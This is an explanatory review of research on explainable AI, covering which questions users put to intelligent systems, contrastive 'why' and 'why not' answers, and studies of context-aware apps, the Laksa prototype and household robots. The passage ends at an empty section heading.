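# Which questions users want an intelligent system to answer, and what "why" and "why not" answers do for understanding and trust

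## What kinds of question can a user put to an intelligent system?

Intelligent systems are programs and devices that decide, recommend or act for a person, usually using data and rules that the person does not see. Examples include a bank's credit model, a navigation app and a chat assistant. When such a system does something unexpected, its user has questions, and the field of explainable artificial intelligence studies how the system might answer them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, describes the field's running hypothesis that people who get explanations will understand a system better and will therefore trust it. The hypothesis leaves open which questions people have and whether the answers they like help them.

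Suppose Maria has a meeting from two to three. Her brother texts her at ten past two, and her phone stores the text silently and shows it at three. She might ask any of the following questions.

| Kind of question | Maria's question | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | What happened to my brother's message? | It arrived at 2:10, and the phone held it until 3:00. |
| Why | Why did the phone hold it back? | The calendar showed a meeting, and the phone holds ordinary messages during meetings. |
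| Why not | Why did the phone not at least vibrate? | During meetings it vibrates only for priority contacts, and he is not one. |
| What if | What would it do if he called twice in three minutes? | It would ring. |
| How to | How can I get his texts during meetings? | Make him a priority contact. |

A why question asks for the reasons the system did something, and a why-not question asks for the reasons it did not do something the user had in mind. A what-if question asks what outcome would follow from conditions the user specifies. A how-to question asks which conditions would have to change to produce a given outcome.

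Miller divides explanatory questions differently, by the reasoning needed to answer them. He groups what-if questions with "how did that happen?" because both require simulating a change to the situation. He ranks why questions as the hardest because the answerer has to imagine that some events had not happened and that others had. The wording of a question also doesn't always show which kind it is. A user who asks "Why is my phone silent?" may want the reason, or may want to know how to turn the sound back on.

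### Reading the system and steering it

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman described two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of evaluation is the effort of working out what state the machine is in and whether the person wanted that state. The gulf of execution is the difference between what the person wants to do and the actions the machine offers. What, why and why-not questions mostly concern evaluation, since their answers help Maria interpret the silence. How-to questions concern execution. What-if questions can concern either, since Maria can use one to check her understanding of the phone or to see what a change would do before she makes it.

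These kinds of question overlap, though. "He is not a priority contact" answers a why-not question and also gives Maria the remedy. "The calendar showed a meeting" is just as true, but the remedy it suggests is deleting the meeting. The philosopher Peter Lipton gives a similar example in *Making a Difference*. His car is belching black smoke and he wants to know why. A complete explanation would include every cause of the smoke, but many of those causes also make the engine run, so removing one may stop the smoke only by preventing the car from starting. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally would be more useful to him.

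### Fact and foil

In Lipton's terms, the smoke is the fact, or what happened, and normal running is the foil, the alternative the asker compares it with. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" The choice of foil matters because a cause that explains the fact against one foil may not explain it against another. In Lipton's example of a famine in India, a drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but explaining why India starved while other countries with the same drought did not requires citing the government's failure to store food.

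People seldom state the foil when they ask why. When the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied that that was where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. The reply is funny because the intended foil is obvious. According to Miller, people mostly ask why about events that surprise them, and the foil is what they expected instead. Listeners who can guess that expectation can therefore identify the foil without being told.

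Maria's plain "why did the phone hold back the message?" has several possible foils, which fit a classification Miller reports from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber. She may be contrasting two things the phone could have done (held the message rather than shown it), two objects (held her brother's message but let her manager's through), or two times (held it today but not yesterday). If she had no meeting yesterday, the calendar explains the contrast between the days, but not the one between her brother and her manager, which depends on the priority list.

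In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, Besch and Gerstenberg tested how listeners infer the contrast behind a "why" question. They gave 200 people fifteen short scenes. In one, only Frank wants cooler air, the air outside is hotter than the air inside, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Then Sally opens the window, and somebody asks why. One group chose the contrast the asker had in mind: Frank opening it, Sally leaving it shut, or Sally turning on the air conditioning. Other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. The chosen contrast correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (.82), followed by closeness (.62) and what people expected beforehand (.58). The three judgements overlapped a good deal, so the ranking is firmer than any separate effect. The participants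 also had only three options each and were told to assume that the asker knew what they knew, which the maker of a phone cannot assume.

Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the scenes to four language models. Judgements of what else could have happened accounted for 67% of the variation in people's choice of foil. The figure was 37% for GPT-5.2, the most recent of the four models, and 3% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. These figures measure how well a model's choices of foil fit its own other judgements, not how often it chose the same foil as people. Still, they give little reason to assume that a chat assistant fills in an unstated foil the way a human listener does.

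Philosophers disagree about whether every why question has a foil. Miller writes that an explanation always has the form "why P rather than Q?", even when Q is implicit, and he counts Lipton among those who hold this view. But Lipton says only that "many" why questions are contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber reject the universal claim. They think that people also ask plain questions of fact, typically from curiosity, and that these call for an unbroken causal story. Shan's review, *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, uses the example of a copper sample that burns green. One can ask why it burned green rather than yellow, or green rather than not at all, but it seems one can also simply want to know what produces a green flame, with no other colour in mind. Shan finds that neither side has proved its case. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive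 Explanation*, proposes a compromise in which each contrastive explanation is a fragment of a full one that nobody ever gives in its entirety.

The weaker claim is enough for designing a phone. A surprised user expected something else, and a good answer will address that expectation. A user who is curious about how the phone sorts her messages may have no alternative in mind, and an answer that only explains why one thing happened rather than another would tell her too little.

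Miller distinguishes foils from counterfactuals by their causal role, though neither happened. A foil is an alternative outcome, such as the phone ringing. A counterfactual, in the sense that matters for causes, is an alternative condition, such as the calendar being empty. "Why did the phone stay silent rather than ring?" is a contrastive question, and its answer identifies what separates silence from ringing. "If the calendar had been empty, the phone would have rung" is a counterfactual explanation, which states how a change in the inputs would have changed the output. A counterfactual explanation can answer a contrastive question, which is perhaps why people so often confuse foils with counterfactuals.

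Lipton thinks that asking why something happened often means asking how things would have been different earlier had it not happened. He calls that question hopelessly vague on its own, since a runner, for example, can lose a race in many ways. Naming the foil narrows the possibilities and holds fixed whatever the fact and the foil have in common. How-to questions are vague in the same way. Any of several changes would have made Maria's phone ring, but most of them would be no use to her.

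### Is the contrastive answer easier to give?

Miller draws on Lipton to argue that a contrastive answer is generally easier to give than a full causal account, because the explainer needs only the difference between the two cases and can find it without knowing every cause of the fact. He illustrates this with an imaginary program that labels pictures of arthropods. Its beetles have six legs, two eyes and two wings, and its spiders have eight legs, eight eyes and no wings. If a user asks why a picture was labelled "beetle" rather than "spider", the program can answer that the animal has six legs, without mentioning its eyes or wings. If the user asks why the label was "beetle" rather than "fly", the number of legs doesn't answer the question, because the program's flies also have six. The answer is then the number of eyes, since Miller lists two for a beetle and five for a fly.

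Lipton's example, which Gijsbers quotes from a later book, is a trip to the theatre. Lipton's taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers* at all, because it does not explain why he went out that night. Gijsbers accepts the example but thinks that one can describe it without a foil, by presupposing that Lipton saw one of the two and explaining why it was *Jumpers*. The difference matters to philosophers but hardly at all to Maria, who gets a short answer either way.

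A contrastive question is easier to answer only when it has a specific foil, the alternative to P, which somebody has to supply or guess. A system that receives a bare "why P?" might read it by default as "why P rather than not P?", but Miller reports Lipton's demonstration that answering this amounts to giving all the causes of P. Answering a contrastive question also sometimes requires information that a seemingly complete explanation leaves out. The textbook derivation of why the mercury rose in a thermometer explains why it rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass, because the derivation assumes that the glass held.

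Miller also expects laypeople to find contrastive answers more intuitive and more valuable, since people explain things to one another this way. The prediction is reasonable, but it rests on studies of human explanation and needs to be tested with users of machines.

### The first systems that answered

Programs were answering such questions decades before the current wave of research. MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, applied hand-written rules and asked the doctor for facts as it needed them. When the program asked for a fact, the doctor could type "why" to see the rule that required it. After a conclusion, the doctor could type "how" to see the rules that had led there. Both words had narrower meanings than in Maria's questions. In MYCIN, "why" meant "why do you want to know?", and "how" asked how the program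 had reached its conclusion rather than how to get a different one.

Andrew Ko and Brad Myers introduced the why-not question with the Whyline, a debugging tool they built at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 2000s. When a program misbehaved, the programmer chose a "why did" or "why didn't" question about its output from a menu, and the tool traced back through the program's execution to find the answer. Crystal, from the same university, applied the idea to desktop software, so that ordinary users could ask why an application had done something and get help undoing it.

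In *PervasiveCrystal*, Vermeulen, Vanderhulst and colleagues brought the menus to a room full of sensors. They knew of a 2009 comparison in which why and why-not answers improved understanding and trust more than what-if and how-to answers did. In their museum scenario, a visitor waves at a screen to start a film and the lights go out. He asks why, and learns that the lights went out because a film started, and that the film started because a camera sensed motion. Later he waves and nothing happens. He picks "why didn't the movie play?", reads that the camera sensed no motion, and finds its cable unplugged. Each why answer comes with an "undo" button and each why-not answer with a "do" button, so the visitor can go from evaluating what the system did to acting on it in one click. All five volunteers in a pilot study found the causes of events this way, but four of them could program, and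 a study of that size can show little more than that the menus worked.

Vermeulen and colleagues also found why-not answers harder to produce than why answers. The software can work out why the lights went out by following its record of the event backwards, but it has no such record for a film that never played. It has to list everything that might have started the film and check what was missing. This is compatible with Lipton's claim, which concerns how few causes the finished answer needs to cite, because a machine can still take longer to find those causes.

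Users of these menus selected a ready-made question, so the software did not have to guess the foil. Their selections are therefore a poor guide to what they would have asked in their own words.

### Four ways to value a question, and how to tell whether an answer worked

Builders of explanation systems have often relied on their own sense of what users need. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, examined the reading list of a workshop on the subject and found that only four of the 17 on-topic papers reported an evaluation with data from human behaviour. They call this small scan merely illustrative. But asking users what they need is not enough by itself either, because "users value this question" can mean four different things.

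A user may ask a question unprompted and in their own words, which is elicited demand, or call it important after a researcher presents it, which is solicited demand. Someone might never think to ask a what-if question and yet tick "very important" beside one on a questionnaire. An answer may satisfy the user, or it may help them understand or use the system better. A user might be satisfied with "the phone noticed that you were busy", even though that answer would not help them predict what the phone will do.

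An explanation can satisfy people without helping them, for a reason psychologists know well. Miller and colleagues report that people judge an explanation more by its usefulness and relevance than by the probability that the cited cause is true, and that they will prefer a simple explanation to a likelier one. Miller adds that the explainer and the listener may want different things. An explainer who wants to win trust may do better with a convincing explanation than with an accurate one.

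Whether an answer helps a user needs its own measures. Objective understanding is knowledge of the system that a person can show on a test. Maria, whose phone filters her messages, has it if she can predict which of tomorrow's messages will get through. Perceived understanding is how well she says she understands the phone. Trust is her stated attitude that she can depend on it, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, in her case letting the phone filter her messages without checking what it held back. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so a user who accepts every recommendation relies on the system heavily but may not be relying on it appropriately.

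None of these measures captures an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reports what actually produced the output. If the phone stayed silent because its speaker had failed, "the calendar showed a meeting" is an unfaithful answer, even though there was a meeting and Maria was satisfied.

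## Which answers did users of everyday context-aware applications want?

Maria's phone is a context-aware application. It uses sensors, a calendar and similar data to work out what she is doing, and it adjusts its behaviour without instructions. *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), by Brian Lim and Anind Dey of Carnegie Mellon University, reports two experiments on what people want to know about such applications. Lim and Dey use "intelligibility" to mean an application's ability to explain what it does. One experiment measured elicited demand and the other solicited demand, and they produced different rankings.

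In Lim and Dey's first experiment, 250 people read scenarios in which one of four applications did something, and they wrote down their questions about it. The 54 scenarios differed in, for example, whether the application had behaved appropriately and how much was at stake. In the second experiment, the researchers supplied the question. Each of the 610 participants saw one type of question with an answer, or no question or answer. Participants rated how much they wanted the information, how satisfied they were and how useful they found the answer.

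Lim and Dey list more questions than Maria does. Input questions are about what information the application used, output questions are about what results it can produce, certainty questions are about how sure it is, and control questions are about how to change its behaviour. Together, "how" and "control" questions cover what Maria would call a how-to question.

| Kind of question | Maria's version | Elicited demand | Reaction when researchers supplied it |
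|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What did the phone go by? | 19.8% | Rated high |
| Why | Why did it hold his message back? | 19.0% | Satisfaction changed by −0.36; usefulness 4.32 of 7, the lowest |
| How | How does it come to hold a message back? | 13.4% | Wanted more than why not |
| Control | Where do I change that? | 10.0% | Rated high |
| Why not | Why did it not vibrate? | 8.2% | Solicited demand 4.57, the lowest |
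| Certainty | How sure is it that I am in a meeting? | 1.7% | Wanted more than why not |
| What if | What would it do if he called twice? | 0.5% | Wanted more than why not |

Output questions also rated high in the second experiment. Input and control questions did well in both experiments, so the reversal mainly involves the other question types. People wrote why questions about as often as input questions, yet they rated why answers the least useful. Almost nobody wrote a what-if question, but people who were shown one wanted the answer more than people who were shown a why-not question wanted theirs.

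### Asking for an answer and liking it

People can want an answer and then find it disappointing, which explains part of the reversal. The 19.0% shows that people wanted something when they wrote "why", while the drop in satisfaction and the 4.32 show what participants thought of the particular answers Lim and Dey had written. Even the 4.32 is slightly above the middle of a seven-point scale, so participants found the why answers middling rather than useless.

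Rarely asked questions could do better in the second experiment because a researcher offered them to users. Many users don't otherwise know that a program may attach a probability to its guess or could show them how it would respond to an imaginary situation. Participants could also rate an answer highly without giving up another, since each saw only one type of question.

The word "why" is also ambiguous. Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *Why these Explanations?* that a user who asks why may only be asking what the inputs were. If Maria asks why her phone is silent, she may only want to know that it has her listed as being in a meeting. Some of the people who wrote "why" in 2009 may likewise have wanted the information in an input answer. If so, the two experiments agree more closely than they appear to in the table, since input answers were rated highly.

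Why-not questions had a different problem in the second experiment, because the researchers chose the foil, the alternative outcome each question asks about. A reader who never expected the phone to vibrate has little use for an explanation of why it didn't. People who write their own why-not questions already have a foil in mind, so the 4.57 may be a better measure of why-not questions supplied by researchers than of those users think of themselves.

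### The "valley of expectation"

Lim and Dey suggest that the why answers did poorly because people expect more from them than from answers to simpler questions, and are more disappointed when a why answer falls short. They call this the "valley of expectation".

If Maria asks what information her phone used, for example, "your calendar" is a complete answer. If she asks why it held back her brother's message, "the calendar showed a meeting" is true but leaves her wondering why a meeting should matter more than her brother. She could be less satisfied with the second answer even though it contains more information.

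The experiment doesn't establish this explanation. The ratings would look the same if the why answers had been worse than the others, whatever people expected of them. To separate the two possibilities, a researcher could ask participants what they expect before showing them the answer, or give the same text to two groups, to the first as the answer to "why" and to the second as the answer to an input question. If the first group liked it less, expectation would be the likely cause. The valley is a reasonable hypothesis, but the pattern could have other causes, including the looseness of the word "why".

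"Why" answers may still help users despite low satisfaction, since they improved understanding in a 2009 comparison. Lim and Dey also ran that comparison, and Vermeulen and colleagues knew of it.

### When people want a why-not answer

The 8.2% for why-not questions is an average across scenarios in which people had very different reasons to ask. People wanted why-not answers more when the application behaved inappropriately, frustrated their goals or depended on outside data.

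When an application behaves inappropriately or frustrates a user's goal, the user has a foil, meaning an outcome they expected or wanted instead. If a phone rings during a funeral, everyone present knows it should have stayed silent. If an application frustrates a goal, even while following its rules exactly, the user can ask why the result they wanted didn't happen. This fits Miller's account of surprise, and Lim and colleagues draw the same connection for why-not questions.

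Outside data probably also matters because users can't see it. If a navigation app relies on a traffic feed and doesn't suggest the usual road, the driver can't tell whether the road is closed, the feed is down or the app now ranks routes differently.

Criticality, meaning how much depends on the outcome, had a separate effect on what people wanted to know. People can want information in a critical situation even when the application behaves well and nothing surprises them. Lim and colleagues note that people also seek explanations to monitor events that are important or costly. If Maria's brother is texting from a hospital, she will want to know how her phone treats his messages even if every one has got through so far, so explanations offered only after a mistake would not meet her need.

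These conditions matter more to a designer than the overall ranking does. A user may look for a why-not answer when the application has just failed to do what she expected, even if hardly anyone wants that answer on an ordinary day.

### How far to trust the 2009 ratings

Participants in both experiments read about the applications instead of using them. Someone who reads about a silenced phone hasn't missed a message, so they have to imagine being annoyed and what they would then ask. The scenario also tells them what happened, whereas a real user may first have to notice that something happened. But scenarios let Lim and Dey vary the situation far more widely than they could have with working software.

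The researchers wrote the answers by hand, which makes it hard to separate users' reactions to a type of answer from their reactions to the particular examples. For instance, the certainty answers all gave figures above 90%, so the results show little about how people would react to an application that reported low certainty.

Lim and Dey later examined this gap in *Investigating intelligibility for uncertain context-aware applications* (2011), a large controlled study of a location-sensing application and a sound-sensing one. Explanations helped when the application was highly certain. They did harm when it behaved appropriately but showed low certainty, presumably because users learned that it had been less certain of a correct result than they had assumed. Users may therefore not react as favourably to certainty answers from less certain systems as they did in 2009.

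The "how" and "why not" answers appear to be swapped in the 2009 paper's table of sample answers. This may be only a printing error, but if participants also saw them swapped, their ratings of those two types would be unreliable. The swap wouldn't affect the elicited figures, because participants in the first experiment wrote questions and received no answers. It also wouldn't affect the low rating for "why" answers.

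### Which answers people opened in a working prototype

Two years after the scenario experiments, Lim and Dey watched people use Laksa, a prototype that could answer questions about itself (*Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, 2011). Laksa showed a person's friends, family and coworkers whether that person was available, semi-available or unavailable. It used rules to infer this from the person's location, movement, surrounding sounds, ringer setting and calendar, and from who was asking. A user could pick one of these factors and choose a question about it from a menu that covered inputs, outputs, why, why not, how to, what if and descriptions of terms. Laksa also displayed the certainty of its inferences.

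Lim and Dey recruited 13 people and dropped one who did not go beyond the training. The other 12 each spent about two and a half hours on three to six scenarios. They acted these out around a university campus, for example by cycling in a gym or crouching to find a book on a library's lowest shelf, while an experimenter followed them and asked them to think aloud. The researchers used previously recorded sensor data so that they could control what Laksa got wrong.

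The explanations people opened depended on their goals. When exploring an application that worked properly, they tried every type. Some used what-if questions to prepare for trouble. Two participants, for example, checked that their families would still see them as available in an emergency. What-if questions had made up 0.5% of what participants asked for in 2009, but here people had a critical situation in mind and a tool for testing it.

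When participants checked on a friend, they mostly looked at inputs and then guessed at a story that would explain them. One man saw that his friend's phone was lying flat and guessed the friend was sleeping or eating. When he then saw that Laksa had detected music, he decided he could probably intrude. Most people asked nothing further unless the friend's status seemed wrong.

Participants used explanations most when Laksa did something unexpected. Some went straight to "why", and one said he did so because he wanted to know why he was available. Lim and Dey take this as a sign that people choose the button whose word matches the way they phrase the question in their heads. This supports the suspicion that the 2009 count of why questions partly reflects a habit of speech. Other participants began with the inputs, which could be quicker. In the library scenario, a coworker's call rang out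 loud because Laksa had wrongly placed the participant in a nearby office, and two people found the mistake quickly by reading the list of inputs.

### Why people passed over "why not"

In the library scenario and elsewhere in the study, some participants asked how to get the status they expected instead of asking why Laksa had not shown it. The library scenario should have been ideal for a why-not question, because Laksa had behaved inappropriately and the participant knew which status it should have shown.

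The choice made their task harder. One woman expected to be semi-available and asked when Laksa would give her that status. It listed three conditions, which she had to compare with the actual situation one by one. A why-not answer would have shown her only the condition that had failed. She also misread the condition that the place had to be the library, thinking it meant Laksa had detected that she was there, when it had actually got her location wrong.

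Lim and Dey suggest that the wording of the why-not answers put people off. One participant complained about their "excessive use of negatives". Some answers were also too technical. For example, Laksa explained why it had not classified a movement as cycling by drawing the angle of the phone and marking the limits that its rules allowed. Another participant compared inputs with how-to answers for a while before he realised that "why not" gave him similar information with less effort.

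These observations make the low rating of why-not questions in 2009 harder to interpret. People may want to know what separates the fact from the foil but not press the "why not" button, because they can work out the contrast from two other answers. A count of opened explanations would then show no interest in why-not answers.

Some participants hardly thought in terms of question types. Laksa explained location with a map on which one bubble marked the user's estimated position and another marked a place such as the library. If the bubbles overlapped, Laksa placed the user there. Several participants asked for "the bubble thing" or "map thing" without choosing a question. Lim and Dey worked out that the same picture could answer seven of their questions. The answers to "Why here?", "why not there?" and "what would put me there?" all depend on whether two bubbles overlap. A similar picture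 would be harder to make for sound, where Laksa weighed many features at once.

### Short answers, and how they mislead

Participants preferred brief explanations. Laksa could give up to nine reasons for a person's availability, and several people complained that this was too many; one suggested three or four. For movement and sound, most people looked at no more than three features. A woman who kept opening explanations about a friend said she felt she was getting less information as she went on, and she began to doubt what she had already concluded.

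This helps explain why people liked the certainty figure, which is a single number. Only 1.7% of the demand elicited in 2009 was for certainty, so its appeal depended on people seeing it. But they used rough rules to interpret it. One participant considered anything above 50% good enough. Another, who liked the certainty figure, accepted Laksa's report that a friend was listening to music because its certainty was 93%. The friend was actually in a meeting, and the participant was confused when he learned this.

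What-if questions could also go wrong because the answers depend on the conditions the user enters, and people make mistakes when they have several to set. In the library scenario, one participant told Laksa to assume that she was in the library with her ringer off. Laksa returned the status she expected, which suggested that the rule worked and that the sensing was at fault. Another participant tried a similar test but forgot to change the location from "office" to "library", so the result did not apply to the library. A third changed three settings but overlooked the calendar entry that determined the result.

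The same explanation could also please one person and annoy another. When participants learned that the library call had come through because of poor location sensing, three forgave Laksa because they now saw how hard it was to tell two neighbouring buildings apart. Two others judged it more harshly because they wrongly expected it to locate them indoors as precisely as satellite navigation does outdoors. An average satisfaction score like the −0.36 from 2009 could hide a similar split.

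### What the prototype can add to the surveys

The Laksa study can't show how much users want each type of answer. It had twelve participants, and Lim and Dey call their results "suggestive rather than definitive". They describe patterns but don't report how often people opened each explanation. Participants had also been trained in all the question types, and an experimenter beside them asked them to investigate. If they had been alone and trying to find a book, they might have silenced the phone without looking for an explanation.

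The menu also shaped the results. Lim and Dey included an explanation only if users could act on it, so they offered what-if questions for availability but not for sound, because nobody could sensibly adjust the underlying sound measurements. They also left out why-not questions about settings that users had chosen by hand. People may never have opened some answers because the menu didn't offer them when they were wanted.

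Still, the study shows the order in which people ask questions, which the 2009 experiments did not. Lim and Dey used this order to propose a menu that shows only one to three types of question at a time. The user would first see what the application had concluded and how certain it was. She could then ask why, look at the inputs or see which other conclusions the application had considered. The menu would offer a why-not answer, or a how-to answer to compare with the inputs, only after that. This gives the user time to form an expectation before "why not" appears, which fits the finding that people want why-not answers when an application disappoints them. Lim and Dey did not test whether the new order would improve understanding.

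In his doctoral thesis, *Improving Understanding and Trust with Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, Lim (2012) concluded that people are willing to use explanation features if they are well designed. Good design matters because many of the Laksa participants' difficulties came from the number of reasons, the negatives and the technical diagrams.

Lim and Dey studied the use of explanations in a working prototype again in 2013, in *Evaluating Intelligibility Usage and Usefulness in a Context-Aware Application*. Lim and colleagues later reported that, across this study and the 2011 one, users reasoned in ways the researchers had not anticipated and preferred different explanations even for the same task. To find out how the application would behave in a new situation, some users asked it a what-if question, while others acted out the situation and then opened the why explanation.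 A log of opened answers would therefore record the same question as "what if" for some users and "why" for others.

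## What do people ask robots, prediction models and chat assistants?

Laksa's users could only choose questions from a menu, but a household robot that understands speech has no menu, so its makers need some idea of what people will ask it. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 such questions from 100 people.

The researchers recruited participants online and showed each one four or five short videos and two written reports, from a pool of 15 videos and seven reports. The videos came from public demonstrations of real robots doing household jobs, such as emptying a dryer or feeding a cat. In one report, the owner comes home from work and reads a list of what the robot did that day. It cleaned the dishes, tidied the living room, washed the windows there and went back to its charger.

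Participants had to write two questions they would want the robot to be able to answer about what they had just seen. The researchers asked for questions "in response to which the robot has to explain itself". In a separate prompt, they asked for two more questions that went beyond the scene. Participants then rated each of their own questions from 1 to 5 for how important it was that a robot could answer it. The researchers threw out 144 entries, most of them commands phrased as questions, such as "Could you clean the fridge?"

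### Mostly questions of fact

One of the researchers sorted the questions into 12 categories.

| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the job | Did you power off the washing machine? | 21.4% |
| Abilities | Can you do that faster? | 12.6% |
| Assessment of its own work | How easy did you find closing the cupboard? | 10.7% |
| Why | Why did you put the eggs in the fridge? | 9.8% |
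| State of the home | What items do we have to make a meal? | 8.1% |
| Time | How long did it take you to tidy the room? | 6.5% |
| How did you know | How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes? | 6.4% |
| Mental state | Did you enjoy the task? | 6.2% |
| Potential issues | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? | 6.1% |
| How did you decide | How did you pick the lunchbox items? | 5.4% |
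| Future actions | Will you dry the dishes after washing them? | 4.3% |
| Technical details | How do you see the objects around you? | 2.7% |

Questions about the job, the home and time make up 36% of the total. A robot could answer most of them from a good record of what it did and when, and of where things are, without explaining its reasoning.

Only 28% of the why questions, or a little under 3% of all the questions people asked, named an alternative, as in "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?" Why-not questions made up 8.2% of what people asked for in Lim and Dey's 2009 study, but some of its scenarios described an application behaving badly, which may have raised that share.

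Following Miller, Wachowiak and colleagues think people expect a contrastive answer even when they leave the foil out. They suggest that a robot asked why it packed an orange could look at which other fruit was on the table to infer the foil. This works for the orange because the possible foils are visible. It would be harder with the eggs, since the asker may have wanted them on the counter, in the pan or in someone else's half of the fridge.

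People asked 77 what-if questions, about 4% of the total compared with 0.5% in Lim and Dey's 2009 study, perhaps because the second prompt invited them to think beyond the scene. None of the 12 categories corresponds to how-to questions. "Can you do that faster?" comes close, but it counts as a question about abilities. The commands that the researchers excluded may have expressed the same wish, since a person who wants a different result from a robot that takes orders can ask for it.

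People may ask about a robot's mental states even if they would disapprove of it expressing emotions. Some participants asked whether the robot had enjoyed its work or found it boring. Yet Wachowiak and colleagues cite a survey by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which 61% of respondents thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions and 19% thought it acceptable.

The variety of the questions is a practical problem for the robot's makers. A language model can produce a fluent answer to any of them, but the answer will be faithful only if the model has access to a record of what happened. If nothing recorded the state of the washing machine, the model may make up an answer. Questions about abilities need different information, such as a list of tasks the robot can do or a way to predict whether it would succeed at a new one.

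### How important people said the answers were

Questions about potential issues got the highest importance ratings, averaging 4.01 out of 5. This category includes the what-if questions, mostly about mishaps and changed circumstances, and questions about how the robot makes sure it does a job correctly. Why questions ranked second to last at 3.58, just above questions about mental states at 3.53.

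These figures aren't simple averages. Each participant contributed about 19 questions, and some people rate everything highly. If those people had asked most of the what-if questions, the category would look important only because of who had asked. Wachowiak and colleagues dealt with this by using a linear mixed-effects model, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = average for the category + adjustment for the person + adjustment for the scenario + remainder

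The model estimates the effects of the person, the scenario and the kind of question together. If someone tends to rate questions half a point higher than other people, the model attributes roughly that half point to her rather than to the kinds of question she asked. It does the same for scenarios that drew high ratings whatever the question.

The gap between potential issues and why questions was 0.43 points, about a tenth of the distance from 1 to 5. It is unlikely to be due to chance, even after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = .0007). But the gap is smaller than the usual variation between people, whose adjustments had a standard deviation of 0.58, so who is asking matters more than whether the question is a "what if" or a "why".

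Why questions ranked second to last, but people still thought it fairly important for a robot to answer them, as no category averaged below 3.5. Only eight of the 66 pairs of categories differed significantly, and two of those involved why questions, which scored below questions about potential issues and "how did you know" questions. Questions about abilities, the second most common category, also scored about 3.6. The statistical model adjusts a person's ratings by the same amount in every category, so it can't represent someone who cares a great deal about mishaps and very little about reasons. If many people are like that, some of the eight differences may be less certain than they look.

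### Experience, and what people have already seen

Participants rated their own experience with robots from 1 to 7. Among the 76 who chose 3 or less, 23.3% of questions were about details of the job and 9.8% were about the state of the home. Among the 24 more experienced participants, the figures were 15.7% and 3.1%. The experienced group asked more about how the robot had made its decisions (by 3.5 percentage points) and about potential issues (by 4.6 points), presumably because they had a better idea of how robots fail.

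These differences are tentative, because 24 people is a small group and the researchers didn't test the differences for significance. "Experienced" is also relative, since only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot.

Experience had no clear relation to how important people thought the answers were, but attitudes were weakly related. People who felt more comfortable with robots, or thought them better for society, rated their questions as more important, with correlations of about .3. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that people who like robots also expect more of them.

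Whether people read a text or watched a video affected their questions more than their experience did. Details of the job were the subject of 36% of questions after a text and 16% after a video. After a video, people asked more questions about the robot's abilities and mental states. This makes sense because people ask for information they are missing. Someone who has watched a robot cook chicken already knows what went into the pan, but someone who reads "I cleaned the dishes" doesn't know which dishes or how. An owner who works beside her robot will probably ask different questions from one who comes home and reads a list of what it did.

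People's questions also depend on the social setting. Wachowiak and colleagues describe an earlier collection by Raza and colleagues of 179 questions that visitors asked a robot at a university open day. These visitors, who had no chores to check, made small talk or asked about the university or the robot's personality and goals.

### Does this count against "why"?

The study offers some evidence that research on explainable AI concentrates too much on why questions, which made up a tenth of the questions and received nearly the lowest rating. But several features of the study weaken that evidence.

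People rated only the questions they had thought of themselves, so the 3.58 measures how much people who asked why cared about their own why questions, some of which may have been idle curiosity. It doesn't measure how much everyone would value a robot that could give its reasons. In the terms used for the 2009 experiments, the ratings fall between elicited and solicited demand. The ratings also don't measure satisfaction, because the participants received no answers.

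The scenarios also contained few surprises. In the demonstration videos, robots mostly did what they were supposed to do, and only a few of the texts described a failure, such as a broken plate. Surprises and failures prompt people to ask why and why not, so these scenarios probably drew too few questions of both kinds. Wachowiak and colleagues say they would like to add videos of errors and broken social norms. Their dataset records which scenario prompted each question, so other researchers could already check whether the broken plate scenario drew more why questions than the waffle scenario.

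Participants were also meeting each robot for the first time. Wachowiak and colleagues note that a new owner may ask what a robot can do, while someone who has lived with it for months may ask why it has changed its routine. The share of why questions could therefore rise as people spend more time with a robot.

It is harder to tell which kinds of question the prompt encouraged. It asked for questions that would make the robot explain itself, which may have produced more why questions than people would ask spontaneously. But it also asked for further questions "beyond" the scene, which pointed people towards abilities and imaginary situations. Because everyone had to write something, the dataset includes questions from people who would have watched the robot fold a shirt and asked nothing.

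One person created the categories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 questions and agreed with the first on 79% of them, which is good agreement for material like this. The boundaries between categories are a more serious problem. "How did you decide" and "how did you know" have their own categories, although both often ask for reasons. Wachowiak and colleagues defend the separation by arguing that someone who asks "How did you decide how much water to use on the plants?" may want to know the procedure, for instance that the robot measured the soil's moisture and compared it with a target. But that would also be a good answer to "Why did you use so much water?"

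Adding these two categories to the why questions raises their share from 9.8% to 21.6%, about the same as questions about details of the job. It also changes the importance ratings, since "how did you know" scored about 3.95, close to the top. People may care more about why the robot believes the chicken is cooked than about why it is stirring.

The larger total is generous, because it includes questions like "How do you know if an item is dishwasher friendly?", which is more about the robot's general knowledge than about anything it did. Even so, nearly four-fifths of the questions fall outside that total. The low rating of why questions is weak evidence that people don't care about reasons, but the frequencies are fairly good evidence that they also want many other kinds of information, such as whether the washing machine is off.

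### An office assistant in 2007

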